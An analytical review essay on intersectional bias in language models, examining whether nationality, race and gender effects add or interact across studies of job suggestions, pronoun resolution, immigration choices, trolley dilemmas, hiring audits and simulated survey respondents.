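In the additive pattern, being a woman and coming from B each raise the share of service jobs by 10 points. Women of B have the highest score, twice that of women of A or men of B, even though nationality and gender don't interact. In the pattern with opposite gaps, women's share of service jobs is 20 points higher than men's in A and 20 points lower in B, so the interaction is 40 points. But all four groups have the same score, because it measures a group's distance from the even split and ignores the direction.

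The even distribution is also a doubtful standard for fairness. A model that suggested the same mix of jobs to everyone would treat all groups alike, but it would have a high distance score if the mix contained many managers and few farmers. In the paper's comparison, Latxa spread its suggestions more evenly over the job categories than Llama 3 Instruct did, but some of its categories contained hardly any women. Llama 3 Instruct favoured certain categories but kept the same gender ratio in all of them. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues judge Llama 3 Instruct fairer and acknowledge that a society may not need equal numbers of people in every occupation.

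The examples fit the separate effects of nationality and gender added together as well as they fit an interaction. Latxa and Llama 3 often gave low-status jobs to women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and high-status jobs to men from Western countries. If a model gives worse jobs to women and worse jobs to people from poorer countries, adding the two effects produces this pattern. Latxa also suggested project management and computing to Canadian men but care work and cleaning to Canadian women. This gender gap within one country would be evidence of an interaction only if it were larger or smaller in other countries, and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

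The best argument for an interaction is in the paper's abstract, which reports that gaps between combined groups persisted even when models showed parity for gender or country individually. If both main effects were zero, any remaining difference would have to be an interaction. But parity on only one attribute is not enough, because a bias on the other could produce the gaps by itself. The results section also makes a weaker claim than the abstract. It describes "moderate balance" on a single attribute, so a small bias on that attribute could remain and add to the bias on the other.

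The claim could still be true. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues released their code and prompts, so other researchers could repeat the experiment and compare the share of each job category with the additive prediction. With 100 combinations and 22 categories, the researchers would make 2,200 comparisons for each model, language and host country, so they would need a strict correction for chance findings. They would also need more than three wordings of the question to show that an interaction does not depend on the phrasing.

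### WinoIdentity

*Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, a more basic task than giving job advice. It started with 1,575 sentences from WinoBias, an older test of gender stereotypes. One sentence says that a librarian helped a CEO to find a book because "she" was asked to, and the model has to fill in whether "she" refers to the librarian or the CEO.

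The WinoIdentity benchmark adds a label to one or both occupations in a sentence, as in "the immigrant librarian". It has 25 labels for ten attributes, including race, age, religion and nationality. Each of the 1,575 sentences is used with two pronouns, 26 label options (25 labels or none) and three label placements, which makes 245,700 prompts.

The researchers measured how confident the model was in the right answer:

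confidence = probability of the correct occupation − probability of the other occupation

A confident and correct model scores close to 1, and a negative score means the model prefers the wrong occupation. The reported result for each attribute is the gap between the highest and lowest average confidence across all combinations of label and pronoun. Nationality has four combinations because its only labels are "American" and "immigrant". These labels don't name a foreign country, and an immigrant can also be an American citizen, so this is closer to a comparison of migration status.

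The table gives the gaps in percentage points when the label describes the person the pronoun refers to. Grammar alone determines who the pronoun refers to in the clear sentences, but not in the ambiguous ones.

| Model | Ambiguous, gender only | Ambiguous, nationality and gender | Clear, gender only | Clear, nationality and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.7 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
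| Mistral 7B | 5.6 | 9.4 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.7 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 2.3 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

Nationality, like age and religion, produced some of the smallest gaps, while labels for wealth and poverty produced gaps of up to 40 points. Pythia's small gaps don't show that it was fair, because it was close to guessing for every group.

Khan and colleagues did not estimate an interaction between nationality and gender, and the widest gap only sets an upper limit on its size. If the effects add, the widest gap is the sum of the two effects. If they don't, the interaction can be up to twice the widest gap, which happens when two opposite corners of the table are high and the other two are low. Llama 3's widest gap in ambiguous sentences was 18.5 points, so the interaction could be anywhere from zero to 37 points. For Pythia, the widest gap was 1.4 points, so the interaction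 could be at most 2.8 points.

Comparing the columns doesn't help either, because the gender-only sentences have no label, and adding any label lowered the models' confidence, even one for a privileged group such as "White" or "cisgender". In the clear sentences, three of the five models had a smaller gap across the four nationality combinations than between men and women without a label. So a sentence about an unlabelled woman is a poor baseline for judging the effect of "immigrant", just as the job prompt with no country was a poor baseline for Mexico.

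One result hints that immigrant women might be a special case. In the ambiguous sentences, Llama 3 was the most confident model on every identity except immigrant women, where Mistral was slightly ahead. But this compares two models rather than two gender gaps.

### Emotions attributed to 110 nationalities

In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) asked models to play a person from a given country and name the main emotion that person would feel in a given situation. For a big fight with one's parents, for example, Google's Gemma 2 answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian. The situations came from ISEAR, an international survey in which people described 7,665 events that had made them feel anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust, guilt or shame. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini answered as people from 110 countries.

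The models attributed shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often to Africans. Llama 3.2 refused to answer about 6% of the time for countries in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 3% to 4% elsewhere. For North Korea, it refused to answer even about harmless situations, such as getting into a crowded bus.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues checked how often the models named the emotion that each respondent in the survey's 16 countries had reported. They then added a gender to the role. Across the regions, the models attributed anger and shame more often to men and fear and sadness more often to women, while joy hardly differed. These gender differences were statistically significant, but the researchers did not test whether they varied by nationality.

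Their accuracy table covers all 32 combinations of country and gender, so readers can check this. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Emotion | Most common gap | Countries with this gap | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Women 6 higher | 16 of 16 | None |
| Sadness | Women 4 higher | 15 of 16 | Austria: women 3 higher |
| Disgust | Men 6 higher | 15 of 16 | Austria: men 15 higher |
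| Anger | Men 6 higher | 13 of 16 | Spain: men 14 higher; Malawi: men 13 higher; Sweden: women 3 higher |
| Guilt | None | 13 of 16 | Norway: women 20 higher; Australia: men 18 higher; China: men 3 higher |

These figures appear to show an almost perfectly additive pattern with a few large interactions, which is more regular than real data should be. The survey contains 1,095 fear events, or about 34 for each combination of country and gender. Even if the answers from four models and three wordings of the prompt were all independent, each gap would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence for sixteen gaps to agree to the nearest point. The isolated exceptions could be real interactions or mistakes in the table. Someone would have to check the underlying answers before using these figures as evidence for or against an additive pattern.

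When a model plays a Zambian woman, its answers show what it associates with Zambian women. It may or may not use those associations when it assesses a Zambian woman, so even reliable figures from role-play would not measure its decisions about people.

### Choosing between immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, studied decisions directly by telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being a US immigration officer and choose which of two applicants was the better case for admission. Each model made 10,000 choices between randomly generated pairs. Each applicant had nine attributes, including gender, education, profession, English skills and one of ten countries of origin. The design copies an experiment that the political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Daniel Hopkins ran with Americans.

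This method is called a discrete choice experiment. It assumes that each attribute adds to or subtracts from an applicant's score, and that the applicant with the higher score usually wins. If two applicants differ by d points, the probability of choosing the one with the higher score is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Being a man lowered the score by 0.34 in GPT-3.5 and by 0.52 in GPT-4. If a man and a woman were otherwise identical, GPT-3.5 would choose the woman 58% of the time and GPT-4 would choose her 63% of the time. This preference for women, which Mao and Zhao call slight, was stronger than in the original experiment with people, where the figure was 53%. Gender still mattered much less than work plans. GPT-4 scored applicants who had a contract with an American employer 4.39 points higher than those who would look for work after arriving.

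Mao and Zhao report that most differences between countries were not statistically significant and conclude that nationality was not a major factor. That describes GPT-3.5 better than GPT-4. In GPT-3.5, three of the nine countries compared with India, the reference country, scored significantly higher (Germany, France and Poland), and the other six did not differ significantly. In GPT-4, five of the nine differed significantly from India. Germany, Poland, Sudan and Iraq scored higher, and Mexico scored lower. The gap between Iraq and Mexico in GPT-4 was 0.61 points, slightly larger than the gap between women and men.

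The models' explanations didn't match their choices. When Mao and Zhao interviewed them, the models rated Poland below Germany and France and suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks. But GPT-4 gave Iraq and Poland the highest scores of the ten countries. An auditor who relied on a model's explanations would have been wrong about which nationalities it favoured.

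Mao and Zhao estimated only main effects and left interactions to future research. Their regression assumes that GPT-4's preference for women, estimated at 0.52 points, is the same for Iraqis, Mexicans and Germans, so it can't test whether the preference varies by nationality. A new analysis of the same data could, because there were about 1,000 applicants for each of the 20 combinations of country and gender. It would need only nine more coefficients, for the interactions between country and gender.

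However, that analysis would detect only large interactions. GPT-4's country effects have a standard error of about 0.12, and an interaction between country and gender would have a standard error about twice that, or 0.24. If the preference for women disappeared for one country, the test would detect the change only a little more than half the time.

### The trolley problem

The most striking differences come from *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, in which Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B whether they would sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In the three versions of the dilemma, saving the five meant pulling a lever, pulling a lever on a track that loops back, or pushing a man off a bridge. The prompt told the model to take on the identity of a person of a certain age, gender and nationality, "with all the typical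 stereotypes". Combining 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders gave 852 identities.

Hatemo and colleagues published the difference between each model's rate of intervention and that of real people with the same nationality and gender. The men and women in the human data also differed, so finding the models' own gender gaps requires adding the human rates back. This table does that for all three versions of the dilemma together. A positive gap means the model intervened more often as a man.

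| Nationality | LLaMA, women | LLaMA, men | LLaMA gap | Mistral gap | Qwen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 80.7% | 86.3% | +5.6 | +10.5 | +5.9 |
| Brazilian | 68.1% | 84.7% | +16.6 | +0.4 | +10.2 |
| French | 90.5% | 84.9% | −5.6 | +21.5 | −0.9 |
| German | 75.6% | 57.5% | −18.1 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Russian | 81.1% | 79.4% | −1.7 | +15.0 | +14.2 |
| Spanish | 71.0% | 62.6% | −8.4 | +5.3 | +1.8 |
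| Average | 77.8% | 75.9% | −1.9 | +10.7 | +6.2 |

LLaMA's average gender gap is less than 2 points, so it would come close to passing a test of gender alone. But it intervened almost 17 points more often as a Brazilian man than as a Brazilian woman, and 18 points less often as a German man than as a German woman. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average, so single-attribute tests can't detect them.

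Hatemo and colleagues mention a strong interplay between nationality and gender, but they did not estimate an interaction or report margins of error. If each identity answered each version of the dilemma once, every combination of nationality and gender has 213 answers, and the difference between two gender gaps has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The 35-point difference between the Brazilian and German gender gaps is nearly six times that, too large to be plausibly due to chance even though these are the two most extreme of six nationalities. Mistral's largest difference, between French and Brazilian identities, is about four standard errors. Qwen's largest is only a little over two, which could easily be due to chance with 15 pairs of nationalities to compare.

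Nationality was the strongest factor in all three models. In LLaMA, nationality accounted for 67% of the variance between the 12 combinations of nationality and gender, gender alone for 1% and the interaction for 32%. In Mistral, nationality accounted for 79%, gender for 15% and the interaction for 6%. In Qwen, the figures were 93%, 4% and 3%.

But the language of the prompts changed along with the nationality. Prompts with French identities were in French, those with Brazilian identities were in Portuguese, and so on, with one translation of each dilemma per language. Changing a person's gender also changed more words in a French prompt than in an English one. LLaMA's reversal might therefore come from the Portuguese and German languages, or from the particular translations, rather than from what the model associates with Brazilians and Germans. Another language model classified each answer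 as an intervention or not, and it may have made different mistakes in different languages.

An experiment can separate country from language by also describing the country in English. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) did this for the gender of people in text that models generate. In Hindi prompts about India, men made up 50.5% of these people when the prompt asked about gender explicitly and 84.4% when it left gender implicit. For prompts about Nigeria, switching from English to Hausa made no detectable difference to the shift between explicit and implicit prompts. The effect of language seems to depend on the setting, and no simple correction would remove it from the trolley results.

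The trolley study is therefore good evidence that a model's gender gap can reverse when a prompt's nationality and language change together. It is much weaker evidence about nationality alone, or about how a model treats real applicants, because the prompts asked for stereotypes.

### The missing studies of current models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to estimate the interaction between nationality and gender in current models' hiring, visa or asylum decisions. The same is probably true of lending and medical triage, though less certain. The closest recent studies each meet only some of these criteria.

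The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran tested the relevant kinds of decisions on much newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.5). However, it used applicants' names to signal race and gender rather than nationality, so all the applicants could have been American.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and 12 pairs of names. The five models favoured women, and removing the names eliminated nearly all of this preference. Nationality did not vary, so the study measures a gender gap for Japanese applicants only. Comparing that gap with one from an American study would not show how nationality and gender interact, because the résumés, jobs and wording would also differ.

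*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) combined nationality with gender in a test of which groups models refuse to write about. It paired groups that had especially high or low refusal rates. For example, "Mexican men" combined the nationality with the highest rate and the gender with the lowest. This is a risky way to look for interactions because the most extreme results are usually due partly to chance, so those groups' rates are likely to be less extreme in the next test. The pair's refusal rate can then differ from the additive prediction even if nationality and gender don't interact.

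Researchers now test for interactions between other attributes. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the gaps directly for race, gender and age, with a correction for multiple tests. The significant interactions were concentrated in three models, with five in Llama, six in Qwen3-14B and one in Phi-4. Three of Llama's five were between race and gender, while all of Qwen's were between race and age. The paper describes interactions as real but "sparse and model-specific". If nationality behaves like race, most models will show mainly additive effects, and an interaction found in one model will be weak evidence of the same interaction in another.

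A proper test would also need a large sample: about 12,500 answers for one kind of decision to detect a 5-point interaction. Vohra and Ravikiran sent each model about 8,100 requests on average, spread over three kinds of decisions. An experiment of that size that varied nationality instead of race could detect a large interaction, but it would probably miss one of 5 points.

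## What hiring experiments on ethnicity and gender add

Most of the experiments on nationality used job suggestions, role-play or grammar questions, and few measured anything an employer would act on. Audits of ethnicity and gender come closer to real decisions, because the model scores or selects job applicants. The largest use enough applications to detect an interaction of one or two percentage points. But most of the audits compare Black and white Americans, and a distinctively Black name on an American résumé gives an employer no reason to wonder about a work permit, a foreign degree or the applicant's English. The sizes and directions of these effects therefore don't carry over to nationality. The audits do show how far a hiring decision can depart from the additive prediction, and what results single-attribute tests give when it does.

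### A racial penalty for men only

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They built each one by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, then adding a random name that signalled one of the four combinations of race and gender. With about 90,000 résumés in each group, the four groups were almost equally qualified on average, although the résumés did not form matched pairs.

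The table compares each group with white men. The last column assumes that an employer takes everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

| | Score | Chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |

In these data, women score 0.452 points higher than men, and Black applicants score 0.074 points lower than white ones, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The race gap is small because two opposite gaps mostly cancel. Black men score 0.303 points below white men, while Black women score 0.156 points above white women. An auditor who tested only gender and race separately would miss this and conclude that GPT-3.5 favours women and hardly responds to race. An and colleagues also compared everyone who was female or Black with white men. This combined "minority" group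 scored 0.099 points higher, although a third of it consisted of Black men, who scored lowest.

The paper doesn't give the interaction, but it follows from the scores:

(0.379 + 0.303) − 0.223 = 0.682 − 0.223 = +0.459

The gender gap is three times as large among Black applicants as among white ones. The interaction is about as large as the main effect of gender and six times the main effect of race. The significance level reported for the race gap implies a standard error of roughly 0.04. The standard error of the interaction is about twice that, so the interaction is five or six standard errors from zero. The advantage of Black women over white women is less certain, at two to three standard errors from zero.

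Names whose gender is unclear are an unlikely explanation. To produce the whole difference, GPT-3.5 would have to recognise the gender of white names only a third as often as it does the gender of Black names.

In the hiring column, the gender gap is 3.1 points among Black applicants and 1.4 among white applicants, an interaction of +1.7 points. Small differences in score can affect hiring because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average gap of 0.3 points could mean that 6 résumés in 100 scored five points lower and that some of those fell below the cutoff.

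The pattern persisted when An and colleagues added a real job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. Women also scored higher in jobs with a large share of women and in jobs with a small share. The Bocconi study of AI-written résumés found that the gender gap reversed between these two groups of jobs, but only where the share of women was very large or very small. An and colleagues split their 20 jobs at the median, which could hide such a reversal.

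An and colleagues' later version, published in *PNAS Nexus*, added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported hiring differences of about 1 to 3 points. In their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers write that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below white men. They also call the bias against Black men consistent across all five, which is too strong if only most of the models had it.

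### Newer models and reversed gaps

The 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues followed the design of a field experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. The three economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and employers contacted white-named applicants 1.6 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. Of the 14 language models in the audit, only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, had a significant bias in the same direction. Nine of the other 13 favoured Black-named applicants, although two of those results would not remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The remaining four showed no significant race gap.

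The gender results cover 13 models and follow the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten models favoured women and two showed no significant gap. These are some of the gaps in percentage points, where a positive number means the model favoured white applicants or men.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
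| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. For gender, the reversal depends on one old model, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. Gao and colleagues requested a one-word yes or no, and GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for 91% of applicants. An and colleagues instead requested a score and counted roughly the top third as hired. The direction of a model's gender gap may therefore depend on the form of the question as well as on the model's age.

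They also report that models favouring Black applicants tend to favour women, and suggest a common cause. Their published gaps give a correlation of about 0.31 across the 13 models, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so there is no sign that the two biases are correlated among the newer models. Even a strong correlation of this kind would not show an interaction, because it compares average gaps between models and does not measure how any one model treats Black women.

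GPT-5.4-mini passes both single-attribute tests, but so would a model with opposite gender gaps for Black and white applicants. Only the man got a callback in 1,738 of the gender pairs, and only the woman in 1,684. If the first group all had white names and the second all had Black names, the gender gaps would be about 7 points in opposite directions, an interaction of 14 points. This is very unlikely, but the published totals don't rule it out. The underlying data could settle the matter. Because the pairs are matched, 24,024 gender pairs for each race would give the interaction a standard error of about 0.24 points, small enough to detect an interaction of 0.7 points reliably.

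Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes another audit, of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, in which women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men. This may still be consistent with the penalty for Black men. The combined minority group in the GPT-3.5 data also scored above white men, so results for minorities as a whole can't show whether Black men share the advantage.

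Smaller audits find less consistent patterns. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared résumés from six race-gender groups with résumés that had no name, and the effects varied by model, type of résumé and group. For human resources jobs, one Gemini model penalised only Black men, but this result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Some of the effects in that audit look enormous because they are measured in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within a group. If a model's scores within each group have a spread of only half a point, a one-point gap between the groups gives d = 2, far above the 0.8 that researchers usually call large. An interaction expressed in Cohen's d has the same problem, so auditors should also report it in points or percentages.

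### The same attributes in different contexts

Question-answering benchmarks can vary the setting, which hiring audits keep fixed. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on two parts of the stereotype benchmark BBQ. One part combines race with gender, and the other combines race with social class, indicated by occupation.

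In one question, a Black man and then a white woman approach someone sitting under a tree, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. In the clear version, the text says that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy cannabis, so the correct answer goes against the stereotype. In unclear questions, the text doesn't reveal the answer. The models mostly answered these correctly with "unknown", so there were few other answers to check for bias.

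The models answered clear questions about race and class more accurately when the correct answer fitted the stereotype, but five of the six answered clear questions about race and gender more accurately when it went against the stereotype. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's bias on one combination involving race will be in the same direction on another. Earlier studies using the same two parts of BBQ also found no consistent pattern.

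These results don't show whether race and gender interact. Boufaied and colleagues kept only questions about two people who differ in both attributes, such as a Black man and a white woman. The scores from GPT-3.5 show why this is a problem. Black men score 0.526 points below white women, and Black women score 0.379 above white men. Adding or subtracting the two main effects predicts both gaps:

−0.074 − 0.452 = −0.526

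−0.074 + 0.452 = +0.378

The effects appear to add up perfectly, although the interaction is 0.459 points. It raises or lowers both people in each comparison by the same amount, so it cancels. The questions that could reveal it most directly, such as those about a Black woman and a white woman, are among those the researchers removed. (With three or more ethnic groups, an interaction can be recovered by linking comparisons, but the fairness measures in the study don't do this.)

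*Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces Inter-JBBQ, a benchmark that does include nationality. It has eight story templates about renting a home, finding a spouse, academic research and everyday manners in Japan. Each story describes two people by up to six attributes. The researchers tested GPT-4o and four versions of Swallow, a Japanese model based on Llama 3.1.

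In one story, several people approach one of two participants at a matchmaking event, and nobody approaches the other. The text doesn't identify which is which, but all four Swallow models picked a woman from the Philippines over a transgender person from the Philippines. In another story, one doctoral student in the humanities becomes an assistant professor and the other gives up. When the text gave no answer, the models made these choices between a woman and a man.

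| Description of both students | Picked the woman | Picked the man | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| From the United States | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| From the United States, earning 5 million yen | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the influence of gender depends on the other attributes and on the social context. These examples support that only weakly, because the two stories involve different nationalities and comparison groups as well as different contexts. Each entry also counts single answers, which are unstable. For a story about a doctorate in the sciences, the published results twice list the choice between a woman and a transgender person with no other attributes. Three of the four models gave a different answer the second time, perhaps because the researchers shuffled the answer options. Yanaka and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few questions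 per combination for statistical analysis.

The evidence is better that the topic affects how often a model guesses. The largest instruction-trained Swallow model correctly answered "unknown" to 59% of the unclear questions about finding a spouse, but to at least 90% of those on each of the other topics. GPT-4o did so more than 99% of the time on every topic. An audit of one kind of decision could therefore miss bias in another, although these percentages don't show which group the guesses favoured.

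### Employers in five European countries

Human employers are a useful comparison, partly because researchers have tested how they respond to applicants' country of origin. In *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace*, Di Stasio and Larsen (2020) analysed an experiment that sent more than 19,000 invented applications to real vacancies in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Each employer received one application. The name, cover letter and language skills indicated the applicant's origin, as did a photo in three of the countries. Country of origin is closer to nationality than what the American audits tested, but it is not the same as citizenship, and the analysis grouped dozens of countries into four categories: white, Black, Asian, and Middle Eastern, North African or Pakistani.

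In Di Stasio and Larsen's hiring experiment, employers responded positively to 34% of men without a migration background and 26% of men of foreign origin. For women, the figures were 39% and 28%. The penalty for foreign origin was 8 percentage points for men and 11 for women, an interaction of −3 points. When Di Stasio and Larsen tested the four origin groups separately, none of the interactions between origin and gender was statistically significant. They also cite a meta-analysis of hiring experiments that found no systematic gender difference in ethnic discrimination.

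The picture changes when the jobs are separated. The penalties below are in percentage points.

| Occupation | Women's share of workers | Penalty for men | Penalty for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 88% | 8 | 12 |
| Payroll clerk | 75% | 3 | 11 |
| Receptionist | 73% | 3 | 14 |
| Store assistant | 66% | 1 | 11 |
| Cook | 45% | 14 | 11 |
| Sales representative | 37% | 7 | 8 |
| Software developer | 15% | 5 | 9 |
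| Skilled trades | 3% | 16 | 14 |

The difference between the two penalties has a standard error of roughly 3 to 7 points, depending on the occupation, so the estimate for any single occupation is uncertain. But the three largest differences, 8 to 11 points, are all in occupations where at least 66% of workers are women.

Di Stasio and Larsen tested this with a three-way interaction, which measures whether the interaction between origin and gender changes with the share of women in the job. It was significant for Black applicants. Their regression implies that Black men face a penalty of about 19 points in a job where 20% of workers are women, but only 6 points where 80% are. Black women face a penalty of about 11 points in both. The interaction between being Black and being a woman is therefore +8 points in the first job and −5 in the second, and it averages close to zero over all jobs.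 A test of both attributes together can miss this interaction if it pools different kinds of jobs, just as a single-attribute test can miss effects that cancel out across the other attribute.

The evidence for the Middle Eastern, North African and Pakistani group is weaker, since its three-way interaction was significant only at the 10% level. Asian and white minority applicants showed no clear three-way interaction. Men of every background also received few callbacks in female-dominated jobs, so a penalty could lower their numbers only a little. That probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in ratios. Among store assistants, majority women received 1.62 times as many callbacks as minority women, while the ratio for men was 1.12.

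### Gendered stereotypes and training text

Di Stasio and Larsen took several of their predictions from gendered race theory, which holds that people's stereotypes of ethnic groups overlap with their stereotypes of men and women. In the American research behind it, people tend to see Black people as more masculine and Asian people as more feminine, whatever their gender. An employer then judges how well an applicant's perceived masculinity or femininity fits the job.

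A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could create an interaction. Suppose employers rate white men +1 and white women −1 on a scale of masculinity, and rate Black applicants one point higher than white applicants of the same gender, which puts Black men at +2 and Black women at 0. If a job seems to call for +1, white men fit perfectly, white women are two points away, and Black men and Black women are each one point away. The stereotype therefore makes Black men fit worse than white men but Black women fit better than white women. This is an interaction in judged fit, even though the effects of race and gender on perceived masculinity simply add. If a job seems to call for −1, the stereotype moves both Black men and Black women one point further from the ideal, so there is no interaction.

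The theory correctly predicts that the effect of origin can depend on both gender and the type of job, but the results gave little support to its more specific predictions. It predicts a smaller penalty for Black women in male-dominated jobs, yet their penalty compared with majority women hardly changed. Asian men faced no clear penalty in female-dominated jobs, as predicted, but neither did men from the other groups. The experiment didn't measure what employers believed about any group, so it can't show that stereotypes caused the differences.

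The subordinate male target hypothesis holds that hostility towards other ethnic groups is directed mainly at their men. The European results did not support it overall. GPT-3.5's scores fit it better, since only Black men lost points because of race.

A language model could learn such patterns from text. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* measured stereotypes about combinations of gender, race and class in a large body of English writing, using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The stereotypes broadly matched real American data, and the most powerful groups appeared most often. Training text therefore contains information about Black women, for example, as well as about women and about Black people. A model trained on it could associate a combination with a particular job without anyone intending it.

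That doesn't prove that the text caused the biases in hiring audits. Most of the newer models favour Black applicants or show no race gap, but if models copied employers, most would favour white applicants, as American employers did in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. VoxDev suggests two possible causes: the training text, and later attempts to remove bias that overcorrected for some groups. Neither An and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested these explanations separately. Researchers could separate them by giving the same résumés to a model before and after its later training. If the interaction were already present before that training, the text would be the more likely source, and if it appeared only afterwards, the later training would be.

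## How a model combines two identities when it decides

An interaction between two attributes means that their effects don't simply add up, but it doesn't show how the model produced the result. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from applicants who lack experience, and half of the men and half of the women lack it. The model might also deduct 5 points from every woman. Or it might treat experienced women the same as experienced men, but deduct 30 points instead of 20 from women who lack experience. In both cases, women score 5 points lower than men on average.

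The flat deduction is an isolated attribute effect, meaning that changing one label shifts the decision by about the same amount, whatever else the prompt contains. The heavier penalty for inexperience could be part of a structural pattern, a recurring way of deciding in which an attribute changes how the model weighs or combines other information.

### Testing for a structural pattern

The most direct test is to vary the label and the other facts together. In the example, if the label has an isolated effect, the gender gap is 5 points at every level of experience. If the label changes the weight of experience, the gap is zero among experienced applicants and 10 points among inexperienced ones. Scores suit this test better than yes-or-no decisions, because even a flat deduction changes the decision only for applicants near the cutoff.

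An auditor also has to check whether the pattern recurs across tasks and wordings. If a model penalises inexperience more in women than in men in one prompt about software jobs, the cause may be something specific to that prompt. The pattern is more likely to be structural if it also appears in other occupations, in loan decisions and under reworded instructions.

A third test is to change the model's reasoning. An auditor can ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, or give it reasoning written about a man with the same record. If the gender gap shrinks when men and women get identical reasoning, the gender label was affecting the decision at least partly through the reasoning. If the gap stays the same, the label was affecting the decision in some other way.

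### Adding, keeping one and compounding

Suppose a model approves 60% of men from country A. Its approval rate is 10 percentage points lower for men from country B and 8 points lower for women from country A. The model could combine these two effects for women from country B in at least three ways.

| | Women of B | Change from men of A | Gender gap in B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding both effects | 42% | −18 | −8 | 0 |
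| Keeping only the stronger | 50% | −10 | 0 | +8 |
| Compounding (one example) | 35% | −25 | −15 | −7 |

A drop of more than 18 points would count as compounding. Adding the effects on the log-odds scale gives 41.9% instead of 42%, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

A model that applies only the stronger effect ignores gender when the applicant comes from B. If both effects are penalties, women from B then do better than the sum of the two effects predicts, and the interaction is as large as the omitted gender effect. If the effects point in opposite directions, women from B can do worse than the sum predicts. For example, with a 10-point penalty for coming from B and an 8-point advantage for women, adding the effects puts women from B 2 points behind men from A, but applying only the stronger effect puts them 10 points behind.

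### Simulated survey respondents

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested how models combine identities when they stand in for survey respondents. Researchers are interested in these simulations because real surveys contain few people from small groups. For example, a single wave of a major US panel has only about 30 Black Republicans.

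The real data came from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, a US survey, between 2017 and 2021. The profiles combined up to three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, education, religion and political party. For each profile and question, a model distributed 1,000 imaginary people across the possible answers. Eight models produced about 21 million of these distributions, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared with the answers of every real subgroup of at least 20 people.

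A model's answer for Black Republicans doesn't reveal whether it used both race and party, so the researchers looked for errors that the model also makes for each group separately. Suppose a question has three possible answers. For Black people in general, the model puts 10 points too many on the first answer and 10 too few on the second. For Republicans in general, it puts 8 points too many on the third answer and 8 too few on the second. If the model uses both race and party, both sets of errors should appear in its answers for Black Republicans.

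| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses both facts | +10 | −18 | +8 |
| The model uses only race | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| The model uses only party | 0 | −8 | +8 |

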